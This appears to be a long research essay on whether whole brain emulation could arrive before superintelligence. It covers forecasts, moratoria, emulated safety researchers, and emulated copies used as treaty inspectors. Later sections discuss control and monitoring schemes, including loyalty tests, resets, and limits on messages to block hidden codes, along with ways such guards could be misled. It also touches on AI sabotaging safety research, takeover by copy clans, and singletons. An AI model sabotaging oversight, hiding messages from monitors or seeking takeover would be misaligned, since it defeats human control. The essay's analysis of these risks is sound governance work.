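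Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a walking fly is weak evidence of an accurate brain model. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains, the team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the link between them by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward. The fly still walked. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network might do the same. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

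The two accounts differ on how Eon's fly learned to walk. The Transmitter reports that the company also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon Systems describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's description is right, the fly's wiring determines when the body turns, grooms or eats, but the Berkeley model had already shown feeding and grooming without a body. A fair test of the wiring's contribution would replace it with a random network and see how much worse the behaviour became. When The Transmitter's article appeared, Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge. Nexithon Technologies reports 91% behavioural accuracy for the fly, but Eon's own account gives no such figure.

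The fly map has since improved. In September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, it is the first map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, with the neck between them intact. Researchers can therefore trace a signal's path from the eyes to the legs, and such paths could eventually replace some of the links Eon set by hand.

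The consortium's reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron if a working year is 2,000 hours. The map still has gaps. Nexithon Technologies reports that only 40.1% of the map's synaptic connections link two proofread neurons. Hobbyists were using the map to control characters in *Minecraft* and *Doom* within days of its release. Given Brunton's experiment, these demonstrations are weak evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly.

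Zebrafish larvae offer a better test of whether wiring predicts activity, because they are transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) report that Google has released a preliminary dataset combining activity and wiring from one fish, with a fully proofread map still to come. They also describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how that circuit learns. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. This is encouraging because plasticity is the largest gap in the functional model, but the study covers only one circuit.

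A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, and they are harder to trace. Schons says that checking the tracing of one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. If every neuron took that long, checking all 70 million would take 1.4 million working years. The 80-fold saving from Google's tracing software would cut that to 17,500 years. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a complete mouse map could take up to 17 years, and that checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, which is only plausible if software does nearly all the checking. A project funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to map about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

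The mapped sample of human brain is less than a millionth of the whole, and nobody recorded the activity of its neurons. The 2024 simulation with 86 billion neurons covered about five minutes of brain activity. Researchers at Fudan University estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of their team, but MRI cannot show individual connections. They also gave each simulated neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

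Stanford's Digital Brain Project instead plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on the results, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). But the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons. The finished model might predict how a brain responds to a film or a task, but it would not include a map of anyone's synapses. The university announced the project only in November 2026, so there is no model to test yet.

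### When could a human emulation arrive?

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, once estimated that emulation was as likely to arrive before 2064 as after it. Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field, is somewhat more optimistic and forecasts an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

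Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could slip by 20 to 50 years, which gives a range from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic mind rather than a copy of a particular person, because developers will have to combine data from many brains, and describes transferring a whole identity as "yet another step up the speculation ladder". An enforcement plan that relies on copies of a trusted person would therefore not be possible until later.

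Kenneth Hayworth, a connectomics researcher who has long campaigned to preserve brains for later uploading, is more pessimistic. After Eon's video appeared, he wrote that uploading even a fly was probably years or decades away, and that a human upload would take many decades and perhaps centuries. Both Schons and Hayworth would like emulation to succeed, so their caution does not come from hostility to the idea.

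AI is moving much faster. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of 2026. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human involvement. The sceptical 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition forecasts that AGI will most probably arrive between about 2031 and 2036, at least a decade before Schons's optimistic date. Even the forecast's outer limit of 2046 is slightly earlier than the late 2040s.

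These forecasts could be wrong about either technology. AI progress might stall for decades, or a government might spend as much on emulation as companies now spend on AI, which, according to the essay, would bring emulation meaningfully closer. Neither seems likely. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, and a field that small would need years to train staff and build laboratories before it could use a sudden, large increase in funding.

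### Would AI speed emulation up?

AI already does a growing share of brain mapping. Google recently made its tracing software faster and more accurate by training it partly on synthetic neurons. AI could also design experiments, fit models to recordings and write faster simulation code. If AI made neuroscience as fast as software development, Schons's dates would be far too late.

Schons expects AI to help enormously with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process. Much of the work is physical, since people have to raise animals and then fix, stain and image tissue. The work also depends on skills that scientists spend years learning in the lab, and each stage must succeed before the next can begin.

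A simple formula shows why the slow steps matter so much. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the new total time, as a share of the old, is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.

If half of a 22-year programme is computation and half is laboratory work, making the computation a hundred times faster cuts the total to about 11 years. Making it infinitely fast would save only about another month. To shorten the programme much further, AI would have to speed up the laboratory work as well.

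AGI could do some of that by running thousands of experiments in parallel with robots and by making better predictions, which would reduce the number of failed rounds. Schons's argument is therefore stronger against the AI of 2026 than against AGI. With AGI, only the delays that biology and chemistry impose would remain, and these appear to add up to about a year rather than decades.

But the same AI would speed up AI research, which is mostly computation and does not have to wait for cells to grow. A system that could take over neuroscience could probably take over AI research too, and would make progress there sooner. For emulation to arrive before superintelligence, someone would have to use such a system to study brains while preventing everyone from using it or similar systems to build better AI.

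### The schedule after AGI

The sceptical essay sets out what would remain to be done if AGI arrived tomorrow.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the functional model | 3–12 months | Cultured neurons take 1–3 months to mature |
| Validate the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each failure requires another scan and another emulation |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation, staining and imaging |
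| Total, if no steps overlap | 7–20 months | |

In the best case for the functional model, molecular simulations supply most of the rules, and laboratories need only two batches of cultured neurons, one to derive the remaining rules and another to check them. That takes three to six months. If the simulations are poor, the laboratories need three or four batches, which takes up to a year.

The mouse stage checks whether the scan has recorded everything that matters. Researchers could teach a mouse a maze, scan its brain and see whether the emulated mouse remembers the route. They could then teach the emulation a new maze to test its plasticity. If the emulation fails either test, they have to work out whether the fault is in the scan, the rules or the simulated body, and try again with another animal. The essay allows for one or two rounds, which is optimistic because no fly emulation has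 yet passed a comparable test.

The human scan comes last because a mistake would be irreversible. Starting it during the mouse stage could save a couple of months, but the project might then discover a flaw in the method too late. With 16,000 fast microscopes, the human scan could be done in a year. Finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000, and the schedule assumes that factories will have built them by the time the scan starts.

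The essay gives six months as the extreme lower limit, assuming about $10 billion of equipment and no failures, and more than a year as a more realistic estimate. Even that may be too short for the plans discussed here. An emulated guard or researcher has to stay sane and loyal for months, and the only direct way to check this is to run the emulation for months. At five times human speed, a test lasting one subjective year takes 2.4 months of calendar time, and longer if a problem forces the team to start again. A cautious team would also want to try the method on monkeys, which the schedule leaves out.

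The essay's schedule of 7 to 20 months assumes that superintelligent AI will trace the neurons almost for free and greatly improve the experiments and simulations. A plan to delay superintelligence would not have that help. A project limited to AI at roughly human level would probably take longer, though nobody has estimated by how much.

### Emulation needs a delay before it can provide one

The first company to reach AGI would not have a year to spare. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months. If the leader stopped to build an emulation, its American rivals would catch up before the mouse stage was over, and its Chinese rivals would probably catch up before the first emulated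 person was ready for work. The leader would need some way to stop its rivals too.

AI companies have so far accepted much shorter delays. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and no incident had prompted the decision. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway.

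Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The two views are compatible because a company can lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while AI as a whole hardly slows, since the company's researchers continue everything except the pretraining run.

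Waiting periods would do more. They require a company that has built a more capable model to wait before using it to develop better ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants legislation that would start with 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect of both waits on two milestones.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
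|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

These estimates are all medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, emulation would need a year or more after AGI, and five months is less than half of that.

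The comparison also makes the waiting periods look more useful than they are. The post-AGI schedule only begins once AI can do most of the neuroscience. A rule that delays such AI by five months also delays the start of the emulation project by five months, so the project gains almost nothing except some extra time for ordinary neuroscience. Emulation needs a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence. If AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work counts as AGI, Lifland's estimates cover only the time before that gap.

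A halt long enough for emulation would be a much bigger step, and people working on AI disagree about whether it is possible. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so great. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. A slowdown on that scale might give emulation enough time, but governments would have to agree to it and enforce it without help from emulated people.

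The halt's length would depend on when it began. If governments froze AI at its 2026 level, emulation would arrive at roughly the pace Schons forecasts, so the halt would have to last at least 22 years. If they waited until AGI and then allowed it to work only on neuroscience, a year or two might be enough. But they would then be keeping many copies of a very capable system running in laboratories full of robots, and trusting everyone not to use it for AI research when the temptation to do so would be greatest.

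The sceptical essay models a moratorium as having a constant risk of collapse. If the risk is *r* per year, the chance that the halt lasts *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A 22-year halt has an even chance of lasting if *r* is about 3%, and a two-year halt has the same chance if *r* is about 29%. The late, two-year halt can therefore be far less stable and still last long enough, although the risk of collapse would probably be higher with AGI already in use.

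Neither emulated guards nor emulated researchers could create the initial delay, so a moratorium has to come first. The guards might take over policing it after human inspectors had kept it going for years, and the researchers might use the time that remained. Brain preservation is the exception, because its effect on people's willingness to wait does not depend on how soon emulation works.

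## Would emulated researchers gain time for safety, or bring superintelligence sooner?

Emulated researchers built before superintelligence exists could both study safety and design AGI faster than anyone else. At the speeds that now look feasible, they would gain little time for safety, and if they were cheap enough for every AI developer to use, AGI would arrive years earlier.

### The lead-time argument

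Salamon and Shulman's argument holds only if the leader in an arms race reaches emulation first, has enough hardware to run its emulated staff at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, and assigns them to safety. It also requires that no rival reaches AGI by another path before the lead runs out. Under these conditions, each emulated researcher gets *L* × *s* years of subjective time, where *L* is the lead in years and *s* is the emulations' speed relative to a human.

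Bostrom gives a more extreme version in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. The leading project is only six months ahead, but its emulated researchers run at 100,000 times human speed, so they have fifty thousand years to work. With enough hardware, the project could also copy them and give each copy a separate part of the problem. If the project used the six months to become a singleton (the world's single highest decision-making authority), its researchers could take as long as they liked.

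Bostrom assumes that the first emulated people are cooperative, patient and concerned about safety. Salamon suggests they might be, because they could live indefinitely and so might take fewer risks, and because they would already have lived through one radical technological change. These are guesses about psychology, and a government in an arms race might not let its staff be patient.

Salamon's example of a four-year lead is optimistic, since the leading AI companies are only months apart. A lead in emulation might last longer because rivals would need their own microscopes and laboratories, but it would help little if a rival built AGI without copying a brain.

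Speed is a bigger problem, because an emulated person could run at up to about five times human speed on current chips, and adding spare hardware would not raise that to a thousand times.

| Speed relative to a human | Subjective time from a six-month lead | Subjective time from a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4 years |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 400 years |
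| 1,000 | 500 years | 4,000 years |
| 100,000 | 50,000 years | 400,000 years |

If the emulations ran at human speed, the project would gain a few extra staff but no extra time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* projects that 1% of the world's AI chips could run 50 emulated people at the end of 2027, up from 20 a year earlier. At five times human speed, 20 emulated people would supply 400 person-years of work over a four-year lead, and 50 would supply 1,000.

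A hundred ordinary researchers would also supply 400 person-years in four years. At $200 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, they would cost $160 million. The 20 emulated people would cost about $28 billion, or 175 times as much. This ratio is worse than the fortyfold difference per hour of thought because emulated people also have to sleep and rest, and their chips keep running while they do. Salamon mentions that one could avoid this by saving a copy at a moment of peak productivity and restarting from it whenever the person tires. But each restart would erase whatever the researcher had learned since the copy was made.

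### How much of safety research is thinking?

Some research that one person could finish in twenty years can't be finished by a hundred people in four. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Teams can divide 900 of these into separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Soares uses the model to criticise safety research that also speeds up AI. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it completes all 900 of the divisible person-years, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

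The model shows that fast minds would be most useful on the four long pieces, although Soares was not writing about emulation. Four emulated researchers running at five times human speed could finish those pieces in five calendar years, while 180 ordinary people did the rest. The computing would cost about $7 billion, and the work would still take a year longer than the four-year lead. At a thousand times human speed, the long pieces would take nine days.

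The model's numbers are invented, and critics doubt that so much safety work can be done without further progress in AI. If researchers need to examine a more capable system before they can make it safe, extra subjective time won't help until somebody builds one.

Emulated researchers would also be limited by experiments. An emulated mathematician could define what it means for an AI to accept correction, and try to prove that a certain design would accept it, without waiting for an experiment. But finding out whether a training method makes models deceptive would require training some models. A 30-day training run would feel like five months to a researcher running at five times human speed, and like 82 years at a thousand times. The experiments would also compete with the emulations for hardware. Trials with human users and negotiations with governments would still move at human speed.

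The formula that limits how far AI can speed up neuroscience applies here as well. If a fraction *f* of safety research is thought, and the rest has to wait for the outside world, then a four-year lead produces as much progress as

4 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

years of ordinary research.

| Share of the work that is thought | Progress at 5 times human speed | Progress at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
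| 50% | 6.7 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 14 years | 40 years |
| 99% | 19 years | 364 years |
| 100% | 20 years | 4,000 years |

The 4,000-year figure therefore assumes that research never waits for an experiment. If even a tenth of the work has to wait, the figure falls to 40 years. That estimate is slightly too low, because researchers with decades to think between training runs would choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Still, mathematics and theory gain the most from speed, and AI systems are already proving new theorems.

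### Would hardware progress seem slower?

Salamon and Shulman think fast minds would have another advantage. Salamon cites Yudkowsky's joke that every 18 months the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. As computer hardware improves, building a dangerous AI takes less skill, while human brains don't get any faster.

Emulated people would speed up along with their computers. If chips became twice as fast and an emulated person also ran twice as fast, a calculation that used to take one subjective minute would still take one. To that person, computers would seem to have stopped improving, so the AI programs under study would not become too fast to follow. Even if the person ran at a fixed five times human speed, a doubling of computing power every 18 months would feel like a doubling every seven and a half years.

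This is an advantage over a biological researcher watching the same AI, but it is smaller than it looks. AI developers get much of their extra computing power by adding chips, which lets them build larger models but doesn't speed up each step of an emulation. Rivals would also keep getting better hardware on the usual calendar schedule, or sooner if emulated engineers helped design it.

### Faster safety research, faster AGI

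Salamon and Shulman don't expect a world with emulated people to last, mainly because emulated researchers could use their speed to build AGI. The talk also describes other ways that world could end. The brain resembles "spaghetti code", so it would be hard to redesign part by part, but experimenters could try random changes on many copies and spread any improvement across all their hardware at once. A clan of copies of one person could take over through economic competition or hacking, and then invent a powerful AI. Or employers could gradually select for minds with useful job skills and little else, until human values had disappeared.

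Salamon regards the present as unstable too, because it can lead to totalitarianism, human extinction, or an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, with or without human control. So the instability of a world with emulated people isn't enough to show that emulation would make things worse. That depends on whether a good outcome is more likely with emulated people or without them, and Salamon tentatively judged that emulation probably improves the chances.

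A simple race shows what is at stake. Suppose that AGI is *A* years of ordinary research away, and that one project has emulated researchers *L* years before its rivals. During the lead the rivals make *L* years of ordinary progress. Then they get emulated researchers of their own and finish the rest *s* times faster. AGI arrives after

*L* + (*A* − *L*)/*s*

calendar years. Multiplying by *s* gives the subjective time that the leader's safety researchers have had by then, which is *A* + (*s* − 1)*L* years. The table takes *A* to be ten years.

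| Speed | Lead | Calendar time until AGI | Subjective time for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emulation | – | 10 years | 10 years |
| 5 times | 6 months | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 5 times | 4 years | 5.2 years | 26 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 months | 6 months | 510 years |
| 1,000 times | 4 years | 4 years | 4,006 years |

In every row with emulation, AGI arrives sooner and the leader's safety team gets more time to think. This might be worthwhile at a thousand times human speed. At five times human speed with a six-month lead, the team gains two subjective years, but AGI arrives more than seven calendar years sooner. Legislators, treaty negotiators and ordinary researchers would have only the remaining calendar time to work in, as would anyone waiting for an experiment.

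The race scenario rests on the assumptions that AGI research requires only thinking and that the rivals can afford to emulate their whole research staff. If the world had only a few dozen emulated people, neither AI research nor safety research would speed up much. Both the benefit and the danger depend on how many emulated people there are and how fast they run, so an advocate can't assume thousands of fast researchers when estimating the safety work and only a handful when estimating the risk.

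Early online debates about emulation as a hedge against dangerous AI focused on who would control the researchers. Opponents pointed out that emulated people would need the same theory of safe AI as everyone else. They might find it sooner, but they would also bring dangerous AI sooner unless somebody managed them closely, which could be impossible once the technology spread. Supporters replied that a leader with emulated people might become a singleton, hold AI development to a safe pace, and spend billions of subjective years designing safe AI. This would be most valuable if safe AI is far harder to build than AI in general, or if nobody can learn to build one without learning to build the other.

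The opponents accepted this for a leader who could ban every other use of emulation. One supporter thought governments would have time to impose such a ban, because the first emulated people would need hardware too scarce for quick commercial use. Current estimates support that prediction but rule out the billions of subjective years, because even one billion would take 200 million calendar years at five times human speed.

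### Could emulated people make AGI less tempting?

Some advocates argue that emulated people would make AI safer even if none of them did safety research. If consulting them were cheap, AI developers could have a person check many more decisions. Fast digital people would also be less outmatched by AI than biological people are. And if they could do much of the work companies want from AI, there would be less reason to build it.

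The argument about incentives is weak. Emulated workers would need breaks and, presumably, rights, so employers would still prefer AI for many jobs. Emulated workers would also make the economy grow faster. If the economy tripled while AI's share of spending halved, AI developers would still have 50% more money, and they could use the computers that companies had built for emulated workers. *Will the emulations save us from the robots*, an early discussion of the question, calls emulations "hardware-expensive" and predicts that people will research AGI "just because they can".

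Having emulated people check AI decisions would cost $8,000 or more per hour of thought, so it would be much cheaper to ask a biological person. The argument that emulated people would be less outmatched by AI is better, but it applies to a world with many emulated people, and at first there would be few.

### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom compares the total risk if de novo AI comes first with the total risk if emulation does. Humanity faces one dangerous transition in the first case but probably two in the second, because people could still build de novo AI after emulation and would have good reason to. Mature AI would be more powerful than emulation and would make it obsolete, except as a way of preserving individual minds.

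Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the later arrival of AI does. The total risk is

*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*.

Emulation should come first only if this is less than *p*, the risk from AI in a world without emulated people. If *e* is 10%, for illustration, and *p* is 50%, emulation only has to reduce the later risk from AI to below 44%. If *p* is 20%, it has to cut that risk almost in half, to below 11%. If *p* is 10%, emulation can't help, because its own arrival carries as much risk as AI would have. Bostrom therefore finds the emulation-first path attractive only for someone quite pessimistic about how biological humans would handle AI.

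Bostrom thinks *q* would be lower than *p*, for two reasons. The first is that emulated people would be faster and more numerous than biological people, so AI would be less of a leap beyond them and easier for them to control. He gives this reason little weight because the gap could still be wide, though it would be narrower if the emulated people were copies of unusually able individuals. The second is the leader's extra subjective time, which shrinks from 50,000 years to two and a half years if emulated people run at five times human speed.

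The size of *e* depends partly on how suddenly emulated people would transform the world. Bostrom gives two reasons why they might do so more slowly than AI. Emulation uses computing power less efficiently, so there would be less spare computing power for it to exploit immediately (a smaller "hardware overhang"). And emulated people might surpass humanity only in speed and numbers, whereas an AI could combine all the available computing power into one superior intellect. A slower change would allow more time to respond. But it would also make it more likely that many competing powers share control (a "multipolar outcome"), which Bostrom doubts would be good.

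*Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's commentary on the chapter, questions whether the change would be slower, because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. A brain model that lacks one essential mechanism might be useless as a worker, then become as useful as the person it copies once somebody adds that mechanism. At present costs, though, even an abrupt success would produce only dozens of workers, and emulation would become much more disruptive when the price fell.

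Bostrom ends with the conditions under which promoting emulation makes most sense:

- You are very pessimistic about people solving the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want.
- You are not too worried about neuromorphic AI, multipolar outcomes or a second transition.
- You expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes.
- You want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

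The last condition follows from the amount of groundwork emulation needs. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least 15 or 20 years away, so accelerating it would matter mainly if AI developed slowly. That would suit someone who wanted superintelligence in time to prevent other threats to human survival, but didn't want to speed up AI before anyone could control it.

The third condition now looks false because AGI will probably arrive well before human emulation. So without a halt to AI development, funders of brain research cannot decide alone which comes first.

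### Cheaper ways to get the same work done

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulated researchers would be a waste of money even if they arrived in time to help. Creating them would probably require AGI, and AGI can transform the economy only if its work costs about as much as human work or less. Much cheaper minds would therefore already be available when emulated people started work. Most of the figures below are based on the essay's prices, which put the cost of running one emulated person at $40,000 an hour.

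| Kind of labour | What $40,000 buys |
|---|---|
| Emulated person | 1 to 5 hours of thought |
| Skilled professional | 200 hours of work |
| Current AI model, running on the emulated person's 20,000 chips | 1,250 to 2,500 copies for an hour |
| Current AI model, at the prices its developer charges | 440,000 to 1.3 million memos of 2,000 words |

The number of memos doesn't measure their quality, and a person might need hours to check one. Future AI models may also need more hardware. If each took 100 chips, the same 20,000 would run only 200 copies. But emulated people would still need a lot of hardware by any of these measures, and according to the essay, they probably will continue to. Evolution had to build the brain from slow chemical parts, and much of what the brain does is unrelated to abstract thought. A smaller network trained to imitate a person faithfully would inherit some of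 this inefficiency.

One reply is that safety research needs workers whom people can trust, because an untrustworthy AI could sabotage the research even if it were cheap to run. But biological researchers can also do this work, using AI tools whose output they check, so emulated researchers would have to offer something that biological researchers with these tools cannot.

An emulated researcher could be a copy of a particular individual. Talented safety researchers often start new lines of work instead of joining someone else's, so adding researchers does not speed up any one line of work proportionally. Copies of a single researcher would at least agree on a direction, though they would also share that researcher's blind spots. A project might pay a great deal for ten copies of someone irreplaceable, but the scan would kill the original, and each copy would cost $70 million per subjective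 year at five times human speed.

The other possible advantage of emulated researchers is speed, which matters most for work that can't be divided among several people. AI competes with them here too, because language models already write far faster than people do. As long as companies are free to keep improving AI, emulated researchers have no obvious job that humans or AI couldn't do for less.

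### What a moratorium changes

The essay makes an exception for a global moratorium, which would stop companies from developing more capable AI and so remove emulated people's strongest competitors. It might also free some hardware. A tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run 200 emulated people at five times human speed, and together they would live 1,000 subjective years per calendar year. However, inspectors would have to permit huge clusters of chips, which a moratorium would try to restrict.

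Human researchers would still be cheaper, and the ban would give them more time too. Emulated people would be worth their cost only if the ban might end before humans could finish. Suppose the ban has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and safety depends on one of Soares's 25-year pieces of work. Human researchers start immediately, and emulated people take over as soon as they exist, working five times as fast.

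| Situation | Time to finish | Chance that the ban lasts that long |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 25 years | 7% |
| AI frozen at its 2026 level, emulation after 22 years | 22.6 years | 9% |
| AGI allowed for neuroscience only, emulation after 2 years | 6.6 years | 50% |

If AI stays frozen at its 2026 level, emulated researchers arrive when the work is nearly done and barely improve the odds. They make a large difference only if AGI builds them, but that AGI could probably do the safety research itself, faster and for much less money.

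A government would therefore have to trust AGI to study neurons but not to work out how to align its successors. That position is defensible because scientists can test a brain model on animals first, whereas a flaw in a theory of alignment might stay hidden until somebody built a superintelligence using that theory. Salamon briefly raised a similar sequence in 2011, in which a partly controlled AGI produces the first emulated people, who then help build a more sophisticated AGI.

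## Could copied minds enforce a ban on superintelligence?

Copies of one well-tested person could make unusually dependable inspectors, and rival governments might let them into secret laboratories. But emulation would have to become hundreds of times cheaper before the copies could watch the world's AI researchers, and millions of times cheaper before they could watch everyone. Human inspectors already exist, and most of the methods for keeping emulated inspectors loyal could also be used on AI monitors. Cheap emulated guards would also be as useful to a tyrant as to a treaty organisation.

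### How a copied guard stays loyal

Shulman described the scheme in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Technicians save the state of a volunteer's emulated brain, and every copy they start from that file has the same motives and loyalties. They can test the copies by offering one a bribe and ordering another to join a coup, while directly observing the software as each copy decides. What they learn applies to every later copy, at least when it starts work.

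Loyalties can change with experience, so operators delete each copy after a short period and start a fresh one from the same file. A government could staff its police, bureaucracy and army this way, and none of the copies would drift from the tested state.

Resets also make a guard easier to validate. Rehearsing a year's work takes months even at five times human speed, but a guard that lasts for one eight-hour shift can rehearse it in 96 minutes, and its rules of plasticity only have to hold for the length of the shift. But the guard then forgets everything that happened during the shift. It can't notice that a laboratory has changed its story since last week unless it reads notes, and whoever controls the notes can mislead it. Identical guards also share weaknesses, so a lie that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

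The volunteer must accept deletion. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not strict identity. On some views of this kind, losing a day and continuing as last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. In that scenario, though, the duplicate continues from the moment of destruction, whereas a deleted guard leaves only copies that never lived through its shift. Shulman's other candidates are people who would accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

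### Joint inspection teams

Two countries that agree to stop AI research each want inspectors in the other's laboratories, but neither wants foreign inspectors to take its secrets home. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China, and they admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Shulman's procedure would reduce that risk:

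1. Each country chooses a person it trusts, and every inspection team includes copies of both.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all its members see the same sensor feeds.
3. Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world to a violation.
4. Outgoing messages are short and public, which leaves little room for hidden codes.
5. Operators regularly return the team to its saved states, erasing what it has learned about the host country.

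Each government needs to trust only its own copies, because one honest copy can raise the alarm. Human inspectors could follow the first four steps, but nobody can erase their memories of what they saw in a weapons laboratory.

The procedure moves some of the trust to the computers, because somebody has to confirm that they are running the published program. The host country may control the building and its power supply. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to AI chips, because methods for checking the chips remotely are immature. The first emulated inspectors would therefore probably need human inspectors to guard them.

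More countries could join by adding copies of their own. If the teams enforced enough agreements, the members would together form a singleton. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton must be able to block any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could qualify. Shulman thinks emulated people would probably want a singleton if they could build one, because the alternative might be endless competition to make minds more productive, even at the risk of insanity or a change of values.

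### Why competition would favour superorganisms

Shulman expects superorganisms to spread even if no government wants them as police. A company whose workers accept deletion can repeatedly restart them at their sharpest, which Shulman guesses might increase output severalfold on short tasks. It can also try a training method on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Once cheap copies had pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, workers who refused deletion could no longer afford the hardware they run on.

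A country could outlaw this, but Shulman imagines economies that double every few weeks, so a rival could soon overpower a country that held back. War would add to the pressure. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss would be like an ordinary round of deletions, because it could replace the lost copies using hardware it captures.

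If this is right, superorganisms could undermine the ban they are supposed to enforce. The draft treaty relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting a violator's project. A government that can lose nine-tenths of its population with little harm is much harder to deter.

But the example assumes a population made up almost entirely of copies. The first countries with emulated people would have perhaps a few dozen of them and many millions of biological citizens, who could not be restored from a file. The economic argument also applies only once prices fall, since an emulated worker who costs $40,000 an hour can't undercut anyone.

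### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post argues that evolution and human institutions have both had ample opportunity to produce large groups with the same values, but have succeeded only on small scales. For example, a firm's staff share more aims than a nation's citizens do. Hanson suspects that a mind's values are tangled up with its skills and habits, rather than stored in a small file that can be copied separately, so they diverge as different parts of an organisation adapt to different work. Finding and correcting the differences could be expensive.

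Saved states are a partial answer, because no army or ant colony has been able to return a member to an earlier state of mind. Their failure to stay united at scale is therefore weak evidence about groups that can. Beren (2026), in a blog post labelled "wildly speculative", similarly argues that human organisations stay limited partly because each brain is isolated in its own skull, whereas AIs can communicate and coordinate easily enough that they might merge into a single "supermind". Neither point shows that emulated people would merge, since their brains would still work like ours.

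Hanson also expects resets to slow innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and combining their minds afterwards may be impossible. If operators keep only one version, it will be worse at each job than a specialist. This is a serious problem for a whole economy but a smaller one for an inspectorate, which could train, test and save one version to read code and another to interview scientists. Each new version would need the full set of loyalty tests.

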